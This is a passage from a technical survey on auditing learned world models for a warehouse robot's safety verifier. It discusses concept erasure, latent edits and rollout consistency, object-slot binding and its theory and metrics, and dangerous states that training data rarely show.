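deletes everything along w, so a probe with those weights gives the same output for every state. Yanai Elazar and colleagues called this approach amnesic probing in 2021. If predictions about people get worse and other predictions don't, the dynamics probably used what the edit removed. One deletion may not be enough, since a concept can occupy dozens of directions, as motion does in V-JEPA 2.

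Erasure is also hard to confine to one concept. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) writes each state as x = f(u, c), where c is the concept and u is everything else. It trains a code for x and a decoder that takes the code and c as inputs. If the code is independent of c and the decoder reconstructs x perfectly, then under a mild further assumption about u, decoding with another value c′ gives exactly f(u, c′), so only the concept changes.

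This works when everything else is independent of the concept. If forklifts usually come with drivers, a code that is independent of "person nearby" cannot fully determine whether a forklift is present. The decoder has to get some of that information from c, so changing c to remove the person also changes the forklift in some scenes. An engineer who sees worse predictions can't tell whether the model was using the person or the forklift.

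Liu and Chen (2026), in *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure*, show how much the conclusions depend on the controls. They trained three small models (a recurrent network, a Transformer and a state-space model), each with three random seeds, on 900 simulated sequences of two objects. The objects moved freely in a third of the sequences and collided in another third. In the rest, one object was out of view for a while. The models predicted eight frames from the previous eight, using object states such as positions and velocities rather than images. Probes identified the type of event perfectly from the models' hidden states.

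The researchers then erased a direction associated with contact or with object permanence, the fact that a hidden object continues to exist. They measured how much the error in predicted positions rose in the relevant frames, and compared this with the effect of three control edits:

| | Contact, during collisions | Permanence, while hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in error | 0.0032 | 0.0071 |
| Excess over a random direction | 0.0018 | −0.0013 |
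| Excess over a random subspace | 0.0014 | 0.0023 |
| Excess over shuffled labels | 0.0019 | 0.0059 |

Erasing a random direction did more damage than erasing the permanence direction, so Liu and Chen describe the evidence for permanence as mixed. Without the controls, permanence would look like a stronger result than contact. Erasing the contact direction did more damage than any control, although erasing a random direction still did over 40 per cent as much. In the state-space models, Liu and Chen decoded predictions from the edited state without running the dynamics again, so a third of the cases don't test whether the effect passes through the dynamics.

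Disabling parts of a network is a cruder form of erasure. When Joseph and colleagues blocked attention between nearby patches and frames in V-JEPA 2, probes could no longer read the direction of motion. The ability to separate possible from impossible events declined more gradually, which fits the earlier sign that the two rely on different features.

### Edits that persist through a rollout

A safety argument needs more than an immediate effect, because the verifier relies on predictions many steps ahead. In August 2026, the same two researchers proposed a stricter test in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026). They edit the latent state once and then let the model run by itself. The resulting trajectory has to match a simulator's counterfactual trajectory, and deliberately wrong edits have to fail.

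Their model has a recurrent state of 192 numbers and predicts the motion of two discs that can collide. To simulate a change in one disc's velocity, they proceed as follows:

1. Give the model the same history twice, with the velocity changed in the last observation of the second run, and record the difference between the two latent states. They do this for 1,024 training cases.
2. Find a few directions U that account for most of these differences.
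3. Fit a formula that takes the present positions and velocities and the requested change, and returns the distance c to move along each direction.
4. In a new case, compute z* = z + Uc once, and run the model for 12 steps without any further observations.

Four was the smallest number of directions tested that passed. Liu and Chen then stopped changing the procedure and repeated it on three newly trained models. Two passed both with and without collisions. The third fell short because only 71 per cent of its collision-free cases passed, but the rule they had registered in advance required only two successes. Making no edit, making a random edit of the same size, and editing the wrong disc or at the wrong time all failed to produce the intended future.

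Edits to position show why such controls are necessary. When the researchers tried to change a disc's position instead of its velocity, the edited trajectories passed the basic accuracy test in all three models. But trajectories with no edit or a random edit also passed, and the test with the wrong disc did not distinguish the intended edit from a misdirected one. If the warehouse engineers shift a latent state to simulate a person stepping 20 centimetres closer, a small final error could likewise mean only that 20 centimetres makes little difference to the outcome.

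An edit can also persist while moving into different directions in the model's latent space. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Compact but Moving*, followed the velocity edits through the rollout. After one step, only 0.8 to 13.7 per cent of the edit, measured by squared length, remained in the original four directions. They used the model's derivatives to calculate where the dynamics carry those directions. These updated directions captured 87 to 97 per cent of the edit after one step and about as much after twelve. An auditor who checked only the original directions would therefore conclude that the edit had vanished, even though the predicted disc was still following its new path.

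The conditions in these experiments differ greatly from those in a warehouse. The models received numbers instead of images, the dynamics were deterministic, and the rollouts included no actions. The training data also included examples of the same kind of velocity change, which an ordinary robot log would not contain.

### Edits that create unnatural states

Editing a latent state may put the model in a condition that no real observation would produce, so its response may be poor evidence of how it normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. If a model's natural states fill a disc of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of the natural state (1, 0) with the second coordinate of the natural state (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. Grant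 and colleagues found that three widely used intervention methods all produce unnatural states in practice.

The unnatural part of an edit is harmless if the rest of the network ignores it, but dangerous if it activates a pathway that no ordinary input uses, because the model can then give the expected answer by an unusual route. For example, the engineers might add a "person" direction to the latent state of an empty aisle and see the model predict a moving person. The pathway responsible might never be active when a real person is there.

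In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026), a different pair of researchers with the same surnames, measured how well this problem can be detected. They planted hidden pathways in four language models so that they knew exactly which edits succeeded through them. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", they tried to detect these false successes by the distance between an edited state and its nearest natural neighbours. The AUC was 0.21 to 0.46, below the 0.5 expected by chance, so the false successes tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine ones.

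Their test keeps later neurons within the range they have in ordinary runs and measures how much of the answer disappears. It worked well when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but poorly when only the combination of neurons was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful edits relied on out-of-range activity, so the problem may be rare. But in Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 per cent for one grammar task when the search for an edit had to avoid the main direction the model uses.

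The warehouse engineers can avoid much of the difficulty by editing the scene. They could record an aisle with and without a mannequin, encode both recordings, and compare the rollouts. Both latent states would then be natural, at least if the encoder treats mannequins like people. The disc experiments included a similar check. Before trusting any latent edit, the researchers verified that the model predicted the right future when given the changed velocity as an ordinary observation.

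### Faithful world models

Rollout tests don't need edits at all. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, define what such a test should find in an ideal model. Let F be the true transition, so that action a turns state s into F(s, a), and let e(s) = h(g(s)) be the latent state that the encoder infers when the world is in state s. The model is faithful if it meets two conditions:

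f(e(s), a) = e(F(s, a)) for every state s and action a

e(s₁) ≠ e(s₂) whenever s₁ ≠ s₂

The first condition means that predicting in latent space gives the same result as taking the action and encoding what happens. The second means that no two states share a code. (It is stricter than the warehouse rule needs, since a safety team can let the model merge some states.)

Latent rollout consistency, or LRC, measures how closely a model meets the first condition. The auditor encodes the start of each recorded episode, rolls the model forward H steps with the recorded actions, and compares the prediction ẑ with the latent state z that the encoder infers from the real observations:

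LRC(H) = 1 − Σ‖z − ẑ‖² / Σ‖z − z̄‖²

The sums run over episodes, and z̄ is the average of z. A perfect rollout scores 1, a prediction no better than z̄ scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider constructed a case in which LRC detects a fault that probing misses. As the world model, they used the true simulator of CartPole, a task in which a cart has to swing a pole upright and balance it. The latent state was the true state, so decoding was perfect. They then added noise to the transitions that the planner used. LRC and the planner's reward fell together, but decoding stayed at an R² of 1 however much noise they added, because a probe doesn't use the dynamics.

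The reverse experiment kept the dynamics exact and added noise to the encoder. LRC collapsed because small errors in the starting state grew over the rollout, but the probes still scored well and the reward could stay high. A low LRC therefore doesn't distinguish encoder errors from dynamics errors.

### High reward with poor rollouts

The main experiment tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM on CartPole, on a pendulum that has to swing upright, and on Reacher, where a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained each model either on images or directly on the simulator's state. The clearest contrasts come from CartPole, including versions that received the true velocities alongside a single image:

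| Model and input | LRC, 10 steps | LRC, 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, simulator state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2, one image and velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM, simulator state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWM, one image and velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

TD-MPC2 earned almost the same reward with useless 30-step rollouts as with good ones. Its training also produces a policy and a value estimate, which may compensate for errors in the dynamics. So a robot that has worked safely for months may still have a world model that is useless to a verifier. LeWM plans only with its dynamics, without a policy or value estimate to compensate for errors. It failed despite an LRC of 94 per cent, because swinging the pole up takes much longer than 30 steps.

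Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider conclude that none of the models solves its task by modelling the environment faithfully. This seems too strong for LeWM trained on the simulator's state, which came very close to doing so on CartPole. The conclusion fits the models trained on images much better, and a warehouse would use that kind.

Part of the trouble is that velocity is harder to recover from the latent states than position. The researchers trained nonlinear probes on these states and expressed their errors as a percentage of the error of a probe trained on shuffled labels. In most conditions, position errors were 0 to 7 per cent and velocity errors 3 to 22 per cent, with much larger velocity errors for models trained on images. A single image doesn't show velocity, so the model has to infer it from several. With three images as input, supplying the true velocities raised TD-MPC2's 10-step LRC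 on CartPole from 30 to 81 per cent, but it did not help DreamerV3.

An error in velocity can matter even if the position is exact. Suppose a worker two metres from the robot approaches it at 1.5 metres per second. One second later the worker is half a metre away. If the latent state encodes a speed of 0.9 metres per second, the rollout predicts a distance of 1.1 metres, so the slow limit doesn't apply.

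Missing velocities are only part of the explanation. In another experiment, the models received the full CartPole state, including velocities, after up to three layers of invertible nonlinear mixing. The mixing removed no information, yet LeWM's LRC and reward both declined as layers were added, and it solved the task with one layer but not with two. Training can therefore fail to find dynamics that use information well, even when the observations contain it.

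The comparison between models is somewhat uneven. The test episodes used random actions, some of them violent. Half of LeWM's training episodes came from the same kind of random policy, whereas TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 learned from data collected while they were being trained to maximize reward. Some of the latter two models' errors may therefore be due to unfamiliar states. The errors still matter to the warehouse engineers, because a verifier has to judge bad plans as well as the ones a good controller would choose.

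### What rollout consistency can miss

A collapsed latent state is easy to predict. An encoder that keeps only the shelves and the robot's position could have an LRC near 1 even though it encodes nothing about people. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also require different states to have different codes. They use probes to look for violations, although a probe that decodes well doesn't prove that there are none.

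LRC can also be high when the model fails to predict the one concept that matters. Suppose the 192 latent variables of a model like LeWM have equal variance, and only one of them tracks the nearest person. If the rollout predicts the other 191 perfectly and does no better than predicting the average for that one, LRC is 191/192, or 99.5 per cent. The encoder determines how much each property affects LRC. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) found that changing a clip's hue moved V-JEPA 2's first-layer representation by about 57 per cent of the typical distance between unrelated clips, and its last-layer representation by 8 per cent. An LRC computed on the first layer would depend heavily on how well the model predicts colours.

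The engineers should therefore apply their readout to the predicted states and compare its outputs with labels for what actually happened, separately for each number of steps ahead. They should count the cases in which a person was within a metre and the readout's output was "no". The labels have to come from an independent source such as a laser scanner. If they came from the readout's own outputs on later images, a readout that detects vests would miss visitors without vests in both the predictions and the labels, and the comparison would not reveal those errors.

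Even this comparison is difficult when the future is uncertain. Suppose a worker 1.5 metres away is equally likely to step to 0.5 metres or 2.5 metres. A model that makes one prediction and minimises squared error will predict the average latent state. If the readout is linear, it gives 1.5 metres, so the verifier doesn't call for slowing down, although the worker will be within a metre half the time. LRC also handles this case poorly. If nothing else varies, it gives the average prediction a score of 0, but gives a model that correctly samples one of the two futures at random a score of −1 on average. A verifier would do better to sample many rollouts and count how often a person ends up too close. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider avoid the problem by testing only deterministic environments, and they average 500 sampled rollouts for DreamerV3.

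The other objection is that the test systems, a pendulum, a cart and a two-jointed arm, are too simple. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider reply that a model that can't learn accurate dynamics here is unlikely to learn them in harder settings. They present the results as counterexamples to the assumption that successful control implies an accurate model, and simple systems are enough to provide counterexamples.

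The specific weaknesses are less certain to carry over to larger models. Speed can already be decoded from V-JEPA 2's earliest layers, so it may have less trouble with velocity than a small model that receives three images. But a warehouse has workers hidden from view, unpredictable movements and far more things to track than CartPole. A good result on CartPole would therefore be weak evidence that a model is safe to use in a warehouse.

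## Object slots as units of audit

A warehouse aisle may contain two forklifts, a ladder and three workers, but the rule about slowing down mentions only people. If a world model has one latent vector for the whole scene, the auditor has to find every worker in the same set of numbers. Object-centric world models instead divide the latent state into slots, z₁ to z_K, each a vector meant to describe one object. The engineers can then train a small readout, r, that takes a single slot and decides whether it describes a person within one metre. The rule becomes

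if r(z_j) is true for any slot j, then speed(a) is at most the slow limit.

The same readout works on every slot, so labelled images of single workers may be enough to train it for an aisle with three. A readout on a scene vector would probably need examples of many arrangements. Many slot models can also output each slot's mask, the set of pixels it accounts for. If r raises a false alarm, an engineer can look at the mask of the slot responsible and see that it covers, say, a coat on a hook.

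All of this depends on binding. Every object needs a slot of its own, and that slot should contain little else.

### How slot attention works

Most of these models use slot attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. An image encoder first turns the picture into feature vectors x₁ to x_N, one for each small patch. The slots start as random draws from a learned Gaussian distribution. The module then repeats four steps, usually three times:

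1. Score how well each patch i fits each slot j: M_ij = key(x_i) · query(z_j) / √D, where key and query are learned linear maps into D dimensions.
2. Divide each patch among the slots with a softmax: A_ij = exp(M_ij) / Σ_l exp(M_il), where the sum runs over the slots.
3. Average the patches that each slot has won: u_j = Σ_i A_ij value(x_i) / Σ_i A_ij, where value is another learned linear map.
4. Feed z_j and u_j into a small recurrent network, which outputs the new z_j.

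The second step normalises the scores over the slots, so the slots compete for each patch. Suppose a patch of a worker's vest scores 2 with one slot and 0 with two others. The first slot gets 79 per cent of the patch, and the others get about 11 per cent each. The update makes the first slot more like the vest, so it tends to get a larger share of similar patches in the next round. Ordinary attention normalises over the patches instead, so all three slots could represent the worker and none the forklift. Because the third step is an average, a worker who covers ten patches produces an update on the same scale as a forklift that covers two hundred.

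Training needs no labels. A decoder turns each slot into a picture and a mask, a softmax makes the masks add up to one at every pixel, and the model is trained to make the weighted sum of the pictures match the original image. This procedure doesn't define objects, so the slots learn whatever grouping makes reconstruction easy. Their order is also arbitrary, so slot 2 may describe a worker in one image and a ladder in the next.

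To predict where a worker is going, a model has to follow that worker from frame to frame. Video models therefore use a small network to predict how one frame's slots will change, and start the next frame's slots from that prediction. SlotContrast, a 2025 method by Anna Manasyan and colleagues, adds a training term that favors slots that stay similar to themselves in consecutive frames and different from the other slots. The older VideoSAUR lacks such a constraint, so a planner that uses it has to search for the best pairing between predicted slots and goal slots.

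Objects can still change slots. In *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Nishimoto and Matsubara (2026) show an example from their model, STICA, in which a blue circle moves to a different slot after a purple cube disappears. They consider this harmless because slots have no order, and for their agent it probably is. But it could cause errors in a verifier that estimates a worker's speed from a single slot. If slot 4 describes a worker three metres from the warehouse robot and, half a second later, a different worker four metres away, the verifier would calculate that one worker is moving away at two metres per second.

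### When slots provably match objects

Most of the identifiability theorems described earlier make assumptions about how the factors vary. The theorems about slots instead make assumptions about how objects combine into an image. The first came from Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*. Each object k has a group of ground-truth factors s_k, such as its position, size and colour. The theorem assumes that:

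- each pixel depends on at most one object (compositionality);
- no object divides into parts that share no information (irreducibility);
- the image determines all the factors;
- the encoder and decoder are smooth inverses of each other, and each pixel the decoder draws depends on at most one slot;
- the slots have exactly as many variables as the objects have factors.

Each slot is then an invertible function of one object's factors, and no two slots describe the same object. This is block-wise identifiability, with one block per object. The objects may depend on each other in any way. For example, forklifts may usually appear with drivers.

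The proof works by counting variables. Suppose a worker and a forklift have three factors each, and the model has two slots with three variables each. If one slot draws the worker's upper half and the other draws the lower half, both need some of the same information, such as the worker's position. Together the slots then need at least seven variables, four for the worker and three for the forklift, but the model has only six. One slot also can't draw both objects, because that would take six variables and each slot has only three.

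Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, allow several objects to affect the same pixel, provided that their contributions add up:

x = g₁(s₁) + g₂(s₂) + … + g_K(s_K).

The learned decoder must have the same form. Each object's picture must determine its factors and respond to them in a sufficiently nonlinear way. The combinations of factors in the training data must also form one connected region. If they fall into two separate regions, slot 1 could describe the worker in one region and the forklift in the other.

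This theorem comes with a guarantee about the decoder that covers new combinations of values each object has already taken. Lachapelle and colleagues trained models on images of two balls that were never both in the upper half of the picture. On a version of MCC that uses rank correlations, the additive decoder scored 91.5 per cent and an ordinary decoder 70.6. On images with both balls high, the scores were 89.5 and 73.7. The guarantee could help an auditor whose logs include workers nearby and forklifts nearby but never both together. It doesn't help if the logs never include a worker within one metre, and it doesn't cover the encoder, which a verifier depends on.

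Real models usually violate the condition on the number of variables. Brady and colleagues tested slot attention and two other methods on images of two to four simple shapes, using slots of 16 variables for objects with five factors. The slots matched the objects better when the reconstruction error was low and few pixels depended on several slots. But the slots also contained information about other objects, which the decoder presumably ignored. A mask therefore shows only what the decoder draws from a slot. The forklift's slot could have a perfect mask and still contain a copy of the worker's position, which the latent dynamics might use. The engineers can check for this by training a probe to predict the worker's position from the forklift's slot.

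### Occlusion, shadows and reflections

In a warehouse, objects constantly block each other from view. When a worker stands in front of a shelf, most pixels depend only on the worker, as the first theorem requires, but pixels along the outline depend on both. Brady and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their theorem doesn't fully cover occlusion. Like most of the earlier theorems, it also doesn't apply to a worker completely hidden behind a pallet.

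Additive images cannot represent occlusion. In a sum, repainting a box from red to blue changes the picture by the same amount wherever the worker stands, but in a real scene it changes nothing when the worker hides the box. Lachapelle and colleagues therefore left out images with occlusion when the balls could move in two dimensions. The masked decoders that people use can represent occlusion, but they aren't additive, because the softmax makes each object's contribution depend on the others.

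Shadows violate both assumptions. Let b be the brightness of a patch of floor and m(p) the share of the light that reaches it when a worker stands at position p. The pixel's value is b × m(p), which depends on two objects and isn't a sum. Lachapelle and colleagues note that their theorem also covers a known invertible function of a sum. Taking logarithms turns this product into the sum log b + log m(p), but doesn't solve the problem of occlusion.

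Reflections can be easier. If a polished floor always adds 20 per cent of the worker's brightness to its own, the result is a sum, so the additive theorem covers it, though the compositional one does not. If a puddle changes how reflective the floor is, the reflection becomes a product too.

*Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) unifies and extends the two theorems. It requires parts of the same object to interact in a more complex way than parts of different objects, and it measures complexity by derivatives. Its most general theorem allows two objects to interact as long as every third derivative of a pixel that involves both objects is zero. For the shadow, differentiating once by b and twice by p gives m″(p), which must be zero, so m would have to be a straight line. But the light on the floor falls and then rises as a worker walks past, so an ordinary shadow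 violates even this condition.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so slots may still work where the theorems don't apply. A harder problem is that the theorems' definition of an object may differ from the safety team's. Brady and colleagues relate irreducibility to the psychological principle that things that move together belong together. By that standard, a forklift and its seated driver are arguably one object, which becomes two when the driver climbs down. A readout trained only on slots for people on foot could miss the driver while they are seated.

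### Scores for binding

Researchers usually measure binding by comparing the slots' masks with labelled outlines of the objects. The foreground adjusted Rand index (FG-ARI) looks at pairs of pixels, ignoring the background. Let S be the number of pairs that share both an object and a slot, A the number that share an object, and B the number that share a slot. Then

FG-ARI = (S − E) / ((A + B)/2 − E),

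where E = AB / (number of all pairs) is the value of S expected by chance. Perfect separation scores 1, and a random division scores about 0. Mean best overlap (mBO) finds the slot whose mask has the highest IoU with each object and averages these values:

mBO = average over objects of max_j IoU(object, mask of slot j).

For video, both scores can treat an object's pixels in all frames as one region, which penalises a slot that switches objects.

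Suppose an aisle contains two forklifts that cover 200 patches each and a distant worker who covers ten. One slot covers the first forklift, and another covers both the second forklift and the worker. FG-ARI is 0.95, because the worker accounts for so few pairs of patches. The best overlaps are 1 and 0.95 for the forklifts and 0.05 for the worker, so mBO is 0.67. The worker's score would be the most informative one for the safety team. FG-ARI also excludes background patches, so it can still be 1 when a slot covers the worker and half the floor. The 98.8 per cent that Locatello and colleagues report for slot attention on simple rendered scenes also excludes the background.

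### Slot quality and planning

In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (August 2026) tested whether better binding improves planning. They took SlotContrast encoders from different stages of training, trained the same kind of dynamics model on each, and measured how often a planner succeeded. On Push-T, a block-pushing task, the success rate correlated at 0.96 with FG-ARI and 0.94 with mBO. But encoders from later in training may be better in other ways too, so these correlations don't isolate the effect of binding.

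On OGBench-Cube, where a simulated robot arm moves a cube, the FG-ARI and mBO scores started high and planning success levelled off early. Nazirjonov and colleagues explain that the large arm dominates both scores, while the small cube, which matters for the task, contributes little. This explanation fits FG-ARI better than mBO, which normally gives each object equal weight. Random actions also succeeded 48 per cent of the time, which left less room for improvement.

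They then compared SlotContrast with VideoSAUR, whose slots fragmented the objects and mixed them with the background. An earlier world model had nevertheless planned well with VideoSAUR, using two additions. One was the agent's own body position as an extra input. The other was masking, which hides some slots during training so that the model has to predict them from the rest. The success rates on Push-T, with one slot hidden, were:

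| Encoder | Neither | Body position | Masking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | 84.7% | 85.3% | 72.0% | 82.7% |
| VideoSAUR | 74.7% | 73.3% | 52.0% | 85.3% |

Adding body position to VideoSAUR, the badly bound encoder, made almost no difference to planning success unless masking was added too. With both additions, VideoSAUR plans as well as SlotContrast does with neither, but an auditor who applies a readout to VideoSAUR's slots might find half a worker in one slot and the other half mixed with a shelf. A high success rate is therefore poor evidence that the slots are well bound.

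When Nazirjonov and colleagues changed the colours of objects, SlotContrast kept the highest success rate and LeWM's collapsed. But DINO-WM, which has no slots, did almost as well as SlotContrast. Both of these models use frozen image features from large-scale pretraining, which may explain more of their robustness than slots do. Every model failed when an object's shape changed, which the researchers attribute to how shape affects contact. If they are right, a slot could bind perfectly to an unfamiliar pallet truck while the model mispredicts how the truck moves when something bumps into it.

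### Objects that come close together

Another experiment makes it less clear when the warehouse rule applies. In *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025) built a world model that represents each object as a "particle" with explicit variables for position, depth, size, transparency and appearance. It reconstructed and predicted images about as well as DreamerV3, but agents trained on its latent states earned less reward. They learned to reach a cube but struggled to grasp and lift it.

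Ferraro and colleagues examined 39 moments at which the robot arm touched the object. The object's variables for position, size and appearance shifted around these moments, starting up to ten frames before contact, when the arm was close but not yet touching. They suspect the shift made the agents unstable. The evidence is limited because they trained each model with only two random seeds and didn't test whether removing the shift would improve control.

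Even so, the shift could matter more to a safety rule than to a robot that lifts cubes. A position readout might be accurate for workers standing alone but wrong for a worker beside a forklift, so the engineers should report its error separately for objects that are close together. Ferraro and colleagues suggest giving the agent a moving average of each object's variables alongside the current values. A verifier that relied on the average would be slower to detect a worker who suddenly steps towards the robot.

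### Too many slots or too few

Most slot models have a fixed number of slots (five in STICA), while the number of objects varies. Nishimoto and Matsubara found that when fewer than five objects were in view, spare slots settled on the horizon. This is harmless as long as r has been trained on enough spare slots to output "no" for them. Having too few slots is more dangerous, because with five slots and six objects, two objects have to share a slot or one gets none.

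Adding slots can cause a different error. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *MetaSlot* that a model with a fixed number of slots can split one object into several. Their method compares each slot with 512 learned prototypes and keeps only one slot per matched prototype. This removes duplicates, but two workers in identical vests might also match the same prototype. The method would then delete one of their slots, and the remaining slots would have to account for both workers.

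### Concepts that are not objects

Even perfect slots would provide only some of the concepts that safety rules need. Distance is a relation between two things, so no single object slot corresponds to it. Supporters of slots can reply that a verifier can compute relations from well-bound slots:

distance = ‖position(z_i) − position(z_j)‖.

This is a good reply for distance. Ten objects form 45 pairs, but the engineers need to validate only one position readout, since the distance formula needs no training. This method works if every relevant object has its own slot, the slot determines the object's position on the floor as well as in the picture, and the readout stays accurate when objects are close together. The verifier also needs the object's extent, because a worker whose centre is 1.3 metres away may have a hand 60 centimetres from the robot.

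Other relations depend on more than the two slots. For example, whether a worker can reach the robot depends on whether a fence separates them, and the fence may be part of a background slot. A model can learn to combine several slots, as Ferraro and colleagues' model does to predict reward, but the engineers would have to audit the learned combination like any other readout.

A spill has no natural boundaries to separate one slot from another. Half a puddle is still a puddle, and its two ends can spread independently, so a spill can violate irreducibility and several slots may divide it anywhere. If the liquid is transparent, its pixels also depend on the floor. It would be better to use a readout on the patches, rather than the slots, to check whether any patch of the planned path is wet.

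Temperature is a property of an object, but an ordinary camera may not show it. A slot could outline a pan perfectly and contain nothing about its temperature until smoke appears. Engineers can fix this by adding a temperature sensor and attaching its reading to the pan's slot.

Absence is the most important case for the warehouse, because the verifier approves a fast move only if no slot describes a person nearby. The lack of such a slot shows that nobody is nearby only if every nearby person has a slot that r recognises. Neither FG-ARI nor mBO measures this directly, so the engineers should count the people within one metre who lack one. They also need to represent the areas the camera can't see, since a missing slot could mean either that nobody is behind the pallet or that the pallet is hiding someone.

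Permission may not be visible in the image. Suppose a technician is allowed to enter the robot's zone only after signing in. The technician looks the same before and after, so no encoder can recover permission from the image. The verifier has to get it from the sign-in system and match that record to the right slot.

### Slots from segmentation models

The engineers could also get the masks from a pretrained segmentation model such as Segment Anything (SAM), which outlines the objects in an image. According to Nazirjonov and colleagues, the world model OC-STORM uses object features derived from SAM, and another world model, Dyn-O, uses SAM to supervise its slots. SlotContrast is in between, because it starts from pretrained image features but learns to group them itself.

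An audit benefits because the engineers can test the outlines against labelled images of people before they train a world model, and can correct errors such as a distant worker who gets no outline. SAM may also be more likely than slot attention to separate a driver from a forklift, since people helped to produce its training outlines.

However, a good outline doesn't ensure good predictions. Nazirjonov and colleagues note that the tests of Dyn-O on unfamiliar game levels measured how realistic the predicted video looked, not how well an agent could plan with it. SAM may also outline a vest instead of the person wearing it. Even a correct outline doesn't guarantee that a slot describes only one object. If the slot's features come from a network that has already combined information from the whole image, the forklift's slot may still contain the worker's position.

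## Dangerous states that training data show rarely or not at all

Probes, slots and rollout tests all need examples of danger, and a well-run warehouse produces few. A world model may represent a dangerous state badly because the state is rare in the training data, as with a worker kneeling beside the robot. The danger may also take up little of each observation, as with a hand reaching round the end of a shelf, or the sensors may not register it, as with the temperature of a pan filmed by an ordinary colour camera. More footage helps with the kneeling worker and a closer camera helps with the hand, but neither shows the pan's temperature.

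### A person's share of the training loss

Suppose a model learns by reconstruction and pays a squared error at every pixel, with brightness running from 0 to 1. A person appears in one frame in 10,000 and fills 0.5 per cent of it. The person's share of the pixel terms is

0.0001 × 0.005 = 0.0000005,

or 5 in 10 million. If the model draws bare floor where the person stands, with a squared error of 0.25 at each of those pixels, the average loss rises by 0.000000125. Now suppose the typical error elsewhere is 1 per cent of the brightness range, which is a squared error of 0.0001. Reducing that by an eighth of a per cent, for example by drawing the shelves slightly better, lowers the loss as much as drawing the person.

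The calculation multiplies rarity by size, so the engineers can compensate for either. Sampling the frames with people 100 times as often raises the share to about 5 in 100,000, and so does giving the person's pixels 100 times the weight. A small share gives the model little incentive to represent the person, but a model with spare capacity may do so anyway, especially if the training data often show people further away, because features that describe a worker at five metres probably help at one metre.

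Reconstruction at least keeps the share above zero, but masking can remove this guarantee. In *Segment to Focus* (2026), the reconstruction loss counts only pixels inside a mask around the agent, and the model's predictions outside the mask turn into a blurred texture. If a mask covered only the robot and its boxes, the loss would likewise not reward a model for representing people.

With a reward-based objective, a dangerous state's share of the loss depends on what the reward penalises. If the reward subtracts 100 points for hitting a person, a model that fails to predict one such penalty in 10,000 frames adds 100² × 0.0001 = 1 to its mean squared error, as much as if it got every ordinary reward wrong by one point. The person's size in the image doesn't affect this error. Some models, including the one in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang,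 2026), compress large rewards logarithmically before predicting them, which removes most of the penalty's extra weight in the loss. A bigger problem is that the logs of a robot that has never hit anyone contain no such penalties.

### Obstacles that latent prediction drops

A model that predicts latent states is not penalized for leaving a person out of them, and the omission may even make its predictions more accurate, because people are harder to predict than shelves. Leaving out unpredictable things can also help planning. In a simulated goal-reaching task, *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) found that latent prediction handled unpredictable noise better than predicting the observation itself, most clearly on the longest tasks.

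The share of the image that changes seems to matter more than the size of the objects. Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, built a pushing task with several small objects. Under the same random actions, 0.37 per cent of the frame changes per prediction step, compared with 0.64 per cent in Push-T. LeWM solves 98 per cent of Push-T trials but solved only 3 of 1,200 on the new task, where probes could not recover the position of the pusher or the objects. Doubling the radius of the objects made no difference, but making more of the frame respond to actions raised the success rate from 0.5 to 53 per cent.

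LeWM's Gaussian term doesn't prevent this, because it keeps the latent vectors spread out without determining what they encode. In a task with two balls, *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) found that distances in LeWM's latent space had a correlation of 0.40 with the position of one ball and almost exactly 0 with the position of the ball the agent had to steer.

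Strohm and colleagues repaired their model by also training a small network to infer the action from two consecutive latent states, which forces the encoder to keep whatever the action affects. Success rose to 35 per cent, and the objects, like the pusher, could be read from the latent state. This might not help the encoder keep a person, because the robot's actions normally don't move people. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) trained a world model with a related action-inference loss, and its encoder still left an obstacle out of the latent state.

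The task was to steer a ball through a small maze with a block in a random place. The block was present in every episode and filled one cell of a five-by-five map, so it was neither rare nor tiny. The researchers rendered 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. A classifier trained on the latent state separated none of the pairs. When the researchers added the safety labels to the world model's training loss, the classifier separated 10 per cent. A separate small encoder, trained only on the labels, separated 86 per cent.

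The warehouse engineers could similarly add an encoder trained only to detect people. But this encoder needs a real image, and the world model doesn't predict the encoder's latent state. So the engineers could use it to check the next action, as in the maze, but not a predicted state ten steps into a rollout.

Mootz and colleagues also give a simple proof that a second encoder can recover information that the first one dropped, but not information that the observation never contained. This suggests that engineers can find out why a probe failed by training a classifier directly on the camera images, with plenty of labels. If the classifier detects the danger, the encoder dropped the information. If it fails too, the images probably don't show the danger.

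### Dangers that the sensors do not show

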